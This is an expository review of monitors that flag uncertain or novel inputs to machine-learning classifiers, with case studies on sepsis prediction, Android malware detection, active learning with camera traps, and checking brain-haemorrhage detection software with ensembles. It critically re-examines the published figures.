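### COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor that can decline to answer

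Sepsis is the body's harmful reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves survival. Hospitals use software that watches patient records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely, but many of the warnings are wrong. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) proposes COMPOSER to reduce these false alarms. The system labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving them a risk score. It makes a new prediction every hour and aims to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. The researchers trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two US hospital systems.

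COMPOSER has three modules. The first prepares the data, which include vital signs and laboratory results. Some of these may be many hours old, so the module multiplies each standardised value by a weight that shrinks with age:

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the network learns α for each variable. A fresh result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two, so an old result moves closer to the average patient's. A small network then condenses the data into 40 numbers.

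The second module, the runtime monitor, has two reference collections called *conformal sets*, one from hours labelled septic and one from other hours. For each set, it adds up the cosine similarities between the new patient's 40 numbers and those of the examples, then reverses the sign to get a nonconformity score. It compares this score with the examples' own scores to get a p-value. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, the case goes to the third module. Otherwise, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate.

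The third module is the primary model, a small neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis. Staff get an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold, which Shashikumar and colleagues set to detect 80% of septic hours in the training data.

The 5% level in the second module does not carry the usual conformal guarantee. The formula leaves out the added 1, which hardly matters if the sets are large. The choice of examples matters more. Shashikumar and colleagues selected them from the training data by how much data was missing and how large the prediction error was, using the cut-offs that gave the best F2 score, a measure that favours recall over precision. A new patient is not exchangeable with these examples. COMPOSER flagged between 14% and 25% of hours, depending on the patient group, which is far above 5% even though some groups came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The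 module is better understood as a novelty detector with a tuned reference set.

In intensive care, it flagged 12% to 14% of septic hours as indeterminate, compared with 25% to 28% of other hours. A median of 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours flagged, which means few patients lost every chance of an alarm.

### Why false alarms fell by 85% but precision barely rose

On data from the intensive care units of the second hospital system, which supplied no training data, Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of input features.

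| | Plain network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Share of non-septic hours without an alarm (specificity) | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right (positive predictive value) | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 |

These numbers are inconsistent if every row counts alarms in the same way. Of every 100 alarms from the plain network, 23 would be right and 77 wrong. Removing 85.5% of the false alarms leaves about 11. If COMPOSER kept all 23 true alarms, its positive predictive value would be 67%. It would fall to 24.3% only if COMPOSER lost more than four-fifths of the plain network's true alarms. That is impossible, because COMPOSER detected 78.9% of septic hours and the plain network would have had to detect more than five times as many.

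Judging by the methods section, the rows appear to use different counts. For the AUROC, the researchers silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. That allows at most one alarm every six hours, or 0.167 per patient hour, so the plain network's 0.296 cannot come from that procedure. The 0.296 is close to a simple hourly count, since 33% of the non-septic hours, which make up 97% of the total, comes to 0.32 per hour. The same calculation for COMPOSER gives 0.090, about twice the published figure. Silencing or the treatment of indeterminate hours might explain the difference, but the methods section doesn't include enough detail to tell.

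With a simple hourly count for both systems, false alarms would fall by about 72%, and positive predictive value would be at most 9% for the plain network and about 21% for COMPOSER. The improvement in positive predictive value may therefore be much larger than the published 1.3 points, and the reduction in false alarms somewhat smaller than published. These figures are reconstructions, and some inconsistencies remain. For example, in the same hospital system's emergency departments, COMPOSER's sensitivity and specificity imply a positive predictive value of 27%, twice the published 13.4%.

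It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the monitor. The plain network lacks the conformal step, but also the weighting of old measurements and the rest of COMPOSER's training method. The main text reports no ablation that removes only the conformal step. If false alarms were spread evenly over non-septic hours, flagging a quarter of those hours would remove about a quarter of the false alarms. The monitor may have removed more if it tended to flag hours that would have produced false alarms.

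COMPOSER's advantage also depended on the setting. In intensive care at the first hospital, it gave 0.029 false alarms per patient hour, compared with 0.132 for a commercial predictor from the records company Epic. In the emergency department, their false alarm rates were almost equal (0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.050 for Epic's predictor), and Epic's predictor had the higher positive predictive value (35.9% against 20.8%). COMPOSER had the higher AUROC there and warned earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's predictor.

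About half of COMPOSER's false alarms concerned patients who, within 72 hours, had another serious problem, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation, so some of these alarms were still useful. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a case labeled indeterminate differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest separating out cases with too much missing data, for which a doctor could order more tests.

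### The deployment in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) studied the use of COMPOSER in two UC San Diego emergency departments. When a nurse opened an at-risk patient's record, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the prediction. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last answer for about 55% of alerts. There were 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse.

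The study included 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the launch in December 2022 and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The published reduction is larger, at 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), because it compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. The model took account of season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and similar factors. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen.

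The reduction in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two sites, an urban hospital that serves many patients with little access to care. The study had no random assignment and no comparable department that went without the alerts during the same months. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment was 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%, which could plausibly explain the lower mortality. But staff training and regular feedback accompanied the launch and could have had the same effect.

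The study compared no group of patients who received alerts from a version without the conformal step, so it provides evidence about the whole alert system but not about the monitor separately. It also included only patients who had sepsis, so it could not measure false alarms, which Shashikumar and colleagues added the monitor to reduce. Boussina and colleagues note that they did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The team has since added a language model that reads clinical notes, and *COMPOSER-LLM* gives a positive predictive value of 52.9% for that version.

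### Rejecting malware that has drifted

Hospital records change slowly, but malware authors change their programs on purpose to escape detection. Security researchers call any resulting change in the data *concept drift*. This term is broader than concept shift, described at the start, in which the correct label itself changes. A new malware family isn't a novel class for a detector that only separates malware from benign software, because "malware" is still the correct label. But the detector often misclassifies it as benign because it looks unlike earlier malware.

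Jordaney and colleagues introduced a monitor for this problem, Transcend, in 2017. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues presented its successor, Transcendent, in *Transcending Transcend* (2020). Both monitors compute a p-value for the class that the primary model predicts. In the main experiment, the primary model is Drebin, a linear classifier that uses the permissions, web addresses and other components in an Android app to classify it as benign or malicious. Apps close to the boundary between the two classes fit neither class well, so they have the highest nonconformity. The p-value is the share of calibration apps in the predicted class that are at least as close to the boundary as the new app. If the detector predicts "benign" and 71% of the benign calibration apps are at least as close, the new app is typical of its class.

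Transcendent uses labelled calibration apps to search for two p-value thresholds, one for each class, rather than flagging at a fixed level such as 5%. It chooses the thresholds that give the best F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15%. Because the developer tunes the thresholds, much as in the experiments of Dang and colleagues, the p-value serves as a score and carries no guarantee on false warnings.

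The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the new dataset. Transcendent offers versions that need less computation. One sets aside part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts a prediction only if most of the ten resulting monitors accept it. A third also uses ten parts but pools their p-values to approximate the original method.

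Barbero and colleagues also found that the first evaluation of Transcend was too easy. It simulated drift by joining two separate malware collections, and the difference between training and test malware was more than three times as large as in apps collected over time. They instead used 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware, and trained on the first year and tested on the next 48 months without retraining. The table shows F1 scores for detecting malware, averaged over those months.

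| Method | No rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values, one calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| p-values, pooled from ten parts | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| p-values, vote of ten monitors | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Classifier's own probabilities, vote of ten | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

The share of apps rejected began near 15% and rose each year. Rejections averaged 26 apps a day, roughly a fifth of all apps in this dataset. That is below the 80 apps a day that an average company's analysts can examine, according to an estimate the researchers cite.

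The F1 score of zero on rejected apps shows only that the classifier missed all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues take it as proof that the classifier was wrong about every rejected app, but F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier labels correctly. Malware made up about 10% of the apps and the monitor rejected about 20%, so at least half of the rejected apps were probably benign. We can't tell from the table how many of those were false warnings.

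### Rejection on newer malware

Transcendent works on a finished classifier, whereas *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trains a malware detector with rejection as a third possible answer, next to "benign" and "malware". It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones. Every rejection carries a fixed penalty. The detector also loses ten times the reward it gave up if it would have classified the app correctly, and gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided if it would have been wrong. This strongly discourages unnecessary rejections. With rejection, DRMD beat the best standard classifier by an average of 14.5 points on a time-averaged F1 score, but the standard deviation across test settings was 12.9.

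Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, ran the same test on DRMD, Transcendent and other methods. They used Android apps from 2021 to 2024, trained on the first year and reported results for 30 months starting in July 2022. Unlike Barbero and colleagues, they updated each classifier every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They set the rejection thresholds without labels, choosing at the start of each month the threshold that would have rejected 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This target averaged 11.7% of new apps.

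The table shows F1 in percent for five of the 16 scores tested. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same kind of features as Drebin. The last column gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones in the first and last six months.

| Classifier and rejection score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share rejected | AUROC on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, distance from boundary | 30.4 | 23.1 | 10.1% | 0.67 → 0.65 |
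| Drebin, Transcendent | 32.2 | 38.2 | 9.9% | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| DeepDrebin, softmax confidence | 38.5 | 31.1 | 9.9% | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | 38.4 | 45.4 | 11.4% | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| DRMD | 43.5 | 43.6 | 10.3% | 0.74 → 0.62 |

Transcendent's four versions still helped, by 6.0 to 7.0 points, but much less than in the earlier test. Even the best result on accepted apps was below the 48% that Drebin reached in that test without any rejection. Nine of the 16 scores lowered F1 on accepted apps.

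Rejection can lower F1 even when it raises accuracy. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware. It finds 50 of these, misses 50 and wrongly reports 30 benign apps, which gives an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 56%. Its monitor then rejects 100 predictions: 25 correct detections, 15 false positives, 15 missed malware apps and 45 correctly labelled benign apps. Accuracy on the remaining apps rises to 94.4%, because 30% of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with 8% of all predictions. But F1 falls to 50%, because the monitor rejected half of the correct detections and only 37.5% of the errors. Herzog and colleagues note that no detections are lost if the monitor's score flags only apps that the classifier labelled benign. Whether rejection helps therefore depends on which predicted class the score marks as uncertain, as well as on how well it ranks errors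 above correct predictions.

For each of the 16 scores, the 400 most uncertain apps in a month included at most a third of that month's errors. The share was 26.7% for Transcendent with DeepDrebin. Typical classifiers in this test were wrong on about 8% of apps, so fewer than one in five of those 400 flagged apps would actually be misclassified. Setting them aside would raise accuracy on the accepted apps by little more than one percentage point, from about 92% to 93%.

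In November 2026, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* listed Transcend and Transcendent alongside newer methods that explain why a sample is unusual or adapt the detector to it. The results of Herzog and colleagues give a reason to want such methods. Every classifier they tested lost F1 over the 30 months despite monthly updates, and 13 of the 16 scores became worse at separating errors from correct predictions. This ability declined faster for Transcendent's scores than for the classifiers' own. Recalibrating the threshold each month kept Transcendent's rejections fairly close to the target, but a new threshold only changes how many apps the monitor rejects and does not make the scores better at ranking errors ahead of correct predictions.

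## Asking a person about flagged inputs and learning new classes

The primary model has no output for a new class, however well a developer sets the monitor's threshold. If a person correctly labels the flagged inputs, those labels can improve both the monitor and the model. A label on a false warning shows that the monitor was too strict, and developers can use labeled novel inputs to train the model on the new class.

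*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) presents *active monitoring*, a loop built around this idea that runs while the model is in use. The same researchers had designed the box monitor, which checks whether hidden activations stay within the ranges seen in training. Their new monitor measures a distance instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

### The active monitoring loop

The system handles each input as follows:

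1. The network predicts a class, and the monitor computes how far the hidden activations are from those typical of that class.
2. If the distance is within the threshold for that class, the system uses the prediction and nobody checks it.
3. If the distance is greater, the monitor flags the prediction and a person supplies the correct label. The system adds the labelled input to its training data.
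4. If the label matches the prediction, the flag was a false warning. The monitor then loosens its threshold for that class, but only if its precision has fallen below a target of 0.9.
5. If the label differs from the prediction, the flag was justified. Once a new class has enough labelled examples, the system retrains the network to recognise it and rebuilds the monitor.

The system usually retrains once it has collected enough examples of a new class to equal 5% of the average number of training examples per class. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so a new digit needs 300. To retrain, the system keeps most of the existing network, replaces its output layer with a larger one, and trains it on the collected data. The system also retrains if the network's measured performance drops below 95% of its original level.

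A flag counts as justified here if the prediction was wrong for any reason.

### The distance and its moving threshold

The monitor first groups each class's training activations into clusters, as the box monitor does. Each cluster has a centre c and, for each neuron i, a radius r_i, taken from the box around the cluster. The distance of new activations p from the cluster is

d = max_i |p_i − c_i| / r_i

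Suppose a cluster has its centre at (0.40, 0.50) and radii of 0.10 and 0.02. A new input with activations (0.45, 0.532) deviates by 0.05 on the first neuron, which is half the radius, and by 0.032 on the second, which is 1.6 times the radius. Its distance is the larger of these ratios, 1.6. Dividing by the radius adjusts for neurons working on different scales, which is why Lukina and colleagues found ordinary straight-line distance unsuitable. If a class has several clusters, the smallest distance applies.

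Each class's threshold d* starts at 1, which is roughly the edge of the box. When the monitor loosens it after a false warning at distance d, the new threshold is

d* + (d − d*) · s*/s

where s* is the number of examples needed to learn a class and s is the number collected for this class so far. With d* = 1, d = 1.6, s* = 300 and s = 600, the threshold rises to 1.3. The monitor would still flag another input at 1.6, and if that were also a false warning, the threshold would rise to about 1.45. The fraction s*/s shrinks as examples accumulate, so a single outlier has less effect.

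Loosening has the same drawback as enlarging a box: the monitor would now also accept a novel input at distance 1.2.

### Five datasets with half the classes unknown

Lukina and colleagues tested the loop on five image collections, using networks initially trained on about half of the classes. They used the datasets' labels in place of a person's answers, and limited each monitor to labels for 5% of the images, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. They compared their monitor with the box monitor, a softmax threshold of 0.9, and random flagging. The table shows each monitor's average precision over five runs, with the highest number of classes learned in brackets.

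| Dataset | Known at start | Label budget | Distance | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.81 (10) | 0.60 (10) | 0.71 (10) | 0.48 (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.74 (9) | 0.54 (9) | 0.70 (10) | 0.50 (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 2,500 | 0.75 (10) | 0.61 (10) | 0.53 (10) | 0.41 (10) |
| Traffic signs | 22 of 43 | 1,960 | 0.67 (37) | 0.70 (38) | 0.75 (34) | 0.29 (25) |
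| EMNIST | 24 of 47 | 11,280 | 0.81 (42) | 0.71 (47) | 0.69 (47) | 0.39 (47) |

The distance monitor was the most precise on every dataset except traffic signs, where softmax confidence did best. No monitor's average reached the 0.9 target.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of inputs. About half of the inputs were novel at first, so even a monitor that flagged everything would have started with a precision of at least 0.5. If half of all predictions are wrong, a precision of 0.81 means that the monitor flags wrong predictions at about 4.3 times the rate of right ones. If only 5% were wrong and that ratio stayed the same, precision would be about 0.18. This estimate is rough because the share of errors changed as the network learned, but most deployed systems could expect a precision far below 0.81. Lukina and colleagues leave settings with few novel inputs to future work.

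High precision also didn't lead to more learning. On EMNIST, the distance monitor learned 42 of the 47 classes, while the other three, including the one that flagged at random, learned all 47. A monitor that flags less often collects fewer examples of new classes, and Lukina and colleagues point out that one that flagged every input would learn new classes fastest. They still prefer fewer false warnings, which makes sense if the person's time is the main constraint. The distance monitor made the fewest requests on four of the five datasets, and its request rate fell as it learned. Some other monitors, especially the softmax one, requested labels more often over time, probably because the retrained network was less confident about classes it had learned from few examples.

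### How good the retrained network was

On traffic signs, the network that learned half its classes while in use reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for a network trained on every class from the start. On MNIST, the accuracies were 0.97 and 0.99. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST (0.79 against 0.91) and EMNIST (0.71 against 0.86), and largest on CIFAR-10 (0.54 against 0.79).

The original CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 83% of images from its five known classes and none from the other five, or about 42% of all test images, so an accuracy of 0.54 is still an improvement. The shortfall isn't surprising, because for CIFAR-10 the researchers lowered the number of examples needed to learn a class to 1% of the usual class size. The network could start learning a class from about 50 labelled images, compared with 5,000 in full training.

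Lukina and colleagues describe the retrained network as an assistant to the monitoring, not a replacement for the original model. The monitoring needs a network trained to recognize the new classes so that it can tell them apart from classes that are still unknown. A developer who wants to deploy the retrained network would need to check separately that it hasn't become worse at the original classes.

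The loop also assumes that someone who knows the right answer is immediately available, but Lukina and colleagues note that in medical imaging such a person may not exist. Retraining takes time too. On a laptop, updating the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes on average, and rebuilding the monitor took up to 41 minutes, on CIFAR-10. A system that can't pause would have to postpone these steps.

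When new classes are rare, labelling takes the most effort. In the earlier worked example, 1% of inputs are novel, and the monitor flags 6,542 predictions in 100,000 inputs. If the novel inputs are spread evenly over ten new classes, the flagged predictions include 80 examples of each class. Collecting 300 examples of each would take 375,000 inputs, and a person would have to label about 24,500 of them to find the 3,000 useful ones.

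### Training the network to help the monitor

The distance monitor works badly if a known class's activations are widely scattered, because a novel input can then land among them. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, an extended version of the same study, retrain the network to pull each class's activations closer together. They can't train it to recognise a future class they know nothing about, so they reduce the monitor's distance on known classes instead. The new training loss is

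L = αβ·L_d + (1 − α)·L_N

where L_N is the usual classification loss and L_d is the monitor's distance. The factor β brings the two losses to the same scale. The weight α depends on the network's current accuracy a and on a minimum a_min that the developer chooses:

α = 1 − 10^(−γ), with γ = (a − a_min) / (1 − a_min)

If the accuracy a falls below the minimum a_min, γ is zero. When a_min is 90%, a network with perfect accuracy gets α = 0.9, so training mostly tightens the clusters. At 95% accuracy α falls to 0.68, and at 90% it is 0, which leaves only the classification loss. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 95%, α dropped, and accuracy recovered within three rounds of training.

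In the active monitoring test, this changed precision very little, from 0.81 to 0.82 on MNIST and from 0.74 to 0.75 on Fashion-MNIST, with traffic signs staying at 0.67. But the network learned 42 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, up from 37. Kueffner and colleagues attribute the low precision on traffic signs to the features that signs share. Once the network has learned most of the signs, a new one can lie very close to a known one.

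They also tested the method without the loop, on networks trained on two classes, half of the classes, or all but one. The monitor's accuracy improved in almost every setting, especially when there were several novel classes, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from catching more errors. False warnings also sometimes increased, because tighter clusters leave less room for unusual examples of known classes.

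### Adding a class without retraining

*Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents PLDA, a system that avoids retraining altogether. It takes features from a large pretrained network that never changes. Its classifier and monitor both use class means and one shared covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis method, and the matrix stays fixed after deployment.

When a person labels a flagged input as a new class, the system updates only that class's mean:

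μ ← (nμ + z) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of examples seen so far and z is the new feature vector. If the mean of one feature is 0.40 after four examples and the fifth has a value of 0.50, the mean becomes 0.42. The means of the other classes stay the same, so the update can't damage what the system learned about them. Ordinary retraining often damages what a model learned earlier, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

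A new class counts as learned only after a set number of updates. Until then, the monitor flags any input close to that class's provisional mean, so a person keeps labelling examples of it. Kaymak and colleagues report that, with features from the vision transformer DINOv2, accuracy came very close to that of a classifier trained on all the classes together. The method depends on those features already separating the new classes.

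### Camera traps in Gorongosa

Such a loop suits wildlife monitoring because new species appear and ecologists already label images by hand. Motion-activated cameras, or *camera traps*, can produce millions of images a year. *Iterative human and automated identification of wildlife images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used photographs taken by 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, between 2016 and 2019.

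They first trained a classifier on 26 categories, mostly species but also "fire" and empty images. They then gave it a second batch of about 106,000 training images containing the same categories and 15 new ones. The monitor used the energy score to flag 21.3% of the images, and people's labels replaced the predictions on those. The system used its own predictions as training labels for the rest. After retraining, the classifier had 41 categories.

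| | Every image labelled by people | Only flagged images labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per class, all 41 | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Average accuracy per class, 15 new | 63.9% | 68.1% |

The classifier trained with fewer human labels had the better average accuracy, but the two classifiers also differed in how they trained. The one with fewer labels used a method that gives rare species more weight, and without this method and the machine-made labels, its average accuracy was only 69.2%. The averages also count every class equally. Accuracy rose from 45% to 60% on servals but fell on two far more common species, from 88.8% to 82.4% on waterbuck and from 87.4% to 79.7% on warthogs. The classifier trained with full human labelling may therefore have identified more images correctly overall.

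The counts for each species add up to roughly 23,000 flagged images that people labelled, of which only about 1,430 (6%) belonged to new classes. That is still about three and a half times as many as they would have found by labelling the same number of randomly chosen images. The monitor missed about a quarter of the images of new classes, and these entered the training data labelled as known species, at least at first.

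The 75.7% the monitor achieved on the 15 new classes is a better guide to how it would handle an unexpected species than another result, in which it flagged 90.1% of novel images, compared with 59.3% for softmax confidence. Those images came from 14 rare categories that Miao and colleagues had also used to tune the monitor, although with different photographs. Even the test on the 15 new classes was easier than real use, because the two batches came from a random split of the same collection, not from successive seasons.

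### What happened on new images

The team then ran the updated classifier on 623,333 unlabelled images that the cameras took later. The monitor accepted 78.7% of the predictions. Two experts checked 1,000 of these and found 88.6% correct, so about 56,000 of the accepted predictions were probably wrong.

A person would need to label the remaining 133,000 images. Miao and colleagues estimate that one expert can label a million images in 200 working days. At that rate, the flagged images would take about 27 working days and the whole collection would take 125.

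Two species in the new images were absent from the training data. African wild dogs had been reintroduced to the park, and leopards had returned on their own. The monitor flagged 20 of 24 wild dog images and 4 of 5 leopard images. This is encouraging for conservation, where a single sighting can matter, but much less useful for teaching the classifier. The 24 flagged images of these species are few to learn from, and they made up about one in 5,500 of all flagged images. The study reports no retraining on them.

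Field tests like this remain uncommon. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies on *active learning* and related methods. In active learning, a model's output determines which examples a person labels next. Of the 66 studies of particular animal groups, 20 described use in a real monitoring project, including the one in Gorongosa. None focused mainly on insects. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps, of which 35% reported field deployment.

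Insect classifiers need a way to handle new classes because scientists have yet to describe more than 80% of insect species. The *Open-Insect* benchmark (2025) covers three regions, including Western Europe, and tests whether a monitor can flag species missing from the training data. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) presents another benchmark that covers the whole process, from detecting new categories and imaging conditions to learning them from a limited number of labels. Its baseline system improved only somewhat on one that ignores novelty.

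### Why flagged inputs make a poor test set

Labels from flagged inputs can be used to train the model, but they are a poor measure of its accuracy because flagged inputs are not typical. In the worked example with 1% novel inputs, the primary model is right on 94% of all inputs but on only 57.5% of the flagged ones. A developer who tested it only on flagged inputs would greatly underestimate its accuracy and would learn nothing about the errors that the monitor accepted.

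McEwen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the labelling budget between training and a representative sample for measuring accuracy. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen accepted predictions, as the Gorongosa team did, gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Few, if any, of the studies in the review counted the labelling that such checks require.

Reported savings in labelling can also be misleading, according to the review. In the seven studies that compared active learning with random selection and reported a saving, active learning reduced the number of labels by 64% on average. But camera traps take many near-identical pictures, so a small share of them may be enough even when chosen at random. In some studies, active learning did no better than random selection. Counting labels can also understate the work, because images that are hard for a model are often hard for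 people too.

### When retraining makes the model worse

Even with correct labels, retraining can reduce accuracy. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) arranged images from 546 camera traps in chronological order. They started with BioCLIP 2, a large model that recognises species without further training. At each site, they retrained it on all the labelled images collected so far, then tested it on images from the next period, usually a month.

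In a detailed comparison of 20 sites, simple retraining lowered average accuracy per species from 75.8% to 53.2%, and the retrained models did worse than the original at every site. At one site, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to a few species dominating each month's images and to changes in both the animals and the background from one month to the next.

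Changing only a small part of the model and giving rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%. The updated model did better than the original at 15 of the 20 sites and worse at five. At four of those five, the original was already at least 84% accurate. In these tests, people had labelled all the training images and the list of species was known in advance. It is harder to train a model only on flagged images when the species also have to be discovered. The safest policy is to keep the old model running until the new one has done better on a representative sample of later images.

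## Checking a model with other models: brain haemorrhage detection

Most of the monitors described so far need the primary model's logits, hidden activations or training data. A hospital that buys software to detect bleeding in the brain has access to none of these. It can see only the CT scan of the head that goes in and whether the software reports a bleed, because the vendor keeps the rest secret. This situation is common, because radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

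A hospital can still train its own models for the same task and check whether they agree with the product. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), built at Stanford. Each of its five *sub-models* gives its own answer for every scan. The confidence score is the percentage of sub-models that agree with the primary model (the one being monitored).

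Because there are only two possible answers, when a sub-model disagrees with the primary model, one of them must be wrong. If the sub-models are reasonably accurate, the primary model will be wrong more often when they disagree with it, though the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. If all five sub-models agree with the primary model, its prediction can be wrong only if all six models made the same mistake.

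The sub-models are convolutional networks with different architectures. Fang and colleagues trained them on 18,370 labelled scans from a 2019 public competition and tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. They monitored two primary models, an FDA-cleared commercial product and an open-source model that had come second in the competition. They retrained the open-source model on half of the competition scans and its monitor on the other half, so that the two shared no training scans. They couldn't rule out overlap with the commercial product's training data, because the vendor doesn't disclose that data.

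### Error rates by level of agreement

The table shows the results for the commercial product.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sub-models agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The product was wrong on 592 scans (20.3%), and at least one sub-model disagreed with it on 454 of these (77%). A monitor that flagged every disagreement would raise accuracy on accepted scans from 79.7% to 91.5%, but it would accept only 55% of scans and give false warnings on more than a third of the product's correct predictions.

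Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The product found 783 of the 1,315 haemorrhages (60%) and reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 scans without one. When all five sub-models agreed, the answer was wrong 12% of the time if it was "no bleed" and 3% of the time if it was "bleed".

These error rates depend on how common haemorrhages are. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed, as in some outpatient settings, and the detection rates stayed the same, answers with full agreement would be wrong less than 1% of the time for "no bleed" but about 34% of the time for "bleed". The 34% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on 21 false positives.

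### Mistakes that all six models share

In the 138 cases where all six models were wrong, they missed 117 bleeds and reported 21 that weren't there. Most of these scans showed either an extremely subtle bleed or something that strongly resembles one on CT.

Such cases would be very rare if the models made mistakes independently. Suppose each sub-model were wrong on 20% of scans, about as often as the product, independently of the product and the other sub-models. The chance that all five would be wrong on a given scan would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. We would expect all five to share less than one of the product's 592 errors, but they shared 138.

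The models' mistakes are correlated because the same scans are hard for all of them. In an analysis of 281 scans, the volume of the haemorrhage had by far the largest effect on whether the sub-models agreed with the product about a bleed. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four commercial products on 436 emergency scans from a hospital in Seoul. All four detected every large haemorrhage but missed between 17% and 35% of the small ones. The median volume of the missed bleeds was less than a twentieth that of the detected ones.

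Correlated mistakes limit how many errors an ensemble can detect. If a share h of the primary model's errors are on scans that every available model gets wrong, disagreement between models can reveal at most the remaining 1 − h, however many sub-models there are. Adding another network of the same kind, trained on the same data, is unlikely to reduce h by much.

Models from different developers may differ more in their false positives. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes of false positives in three products at a Stockholm hospital. For one product, 85 of 110 false positives were on the membrane between the two halves of the brain or on nearby veins. The other two products each had only 7 there. Combining products might therefore expose more false positives than combining similar networks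 does, although the study didn't test this.

### Gains and false warnings at three prevalences

Flagging every disagreement would give radiologists too many false warnings, so Fang and colleagues' monitor flags a "bleed" prediction only if at least three of the five sub-models disagree with it, and a "no bleed" prediction only if all five do. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement. They don't describe using a separate set of scans to choose them, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

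They resampled the test scans to simulate settings where 30%, 15% and 5% of patients have a haemorrhage. The gain in the table is the relative increase in accuracy, in percent, assuming a radiologist reviews every flagged case and always gets it right. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and the counts above.

| Scans with a bleed | Product's prediction | Relative gain in accuracy | False warnings | Errors flagged per 10,000 scans | Correct predictions flagged per 10,000 scans |
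|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 84 | 89 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 98 | 45 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 113 | 14 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 229 | 110 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 37 | 140 |

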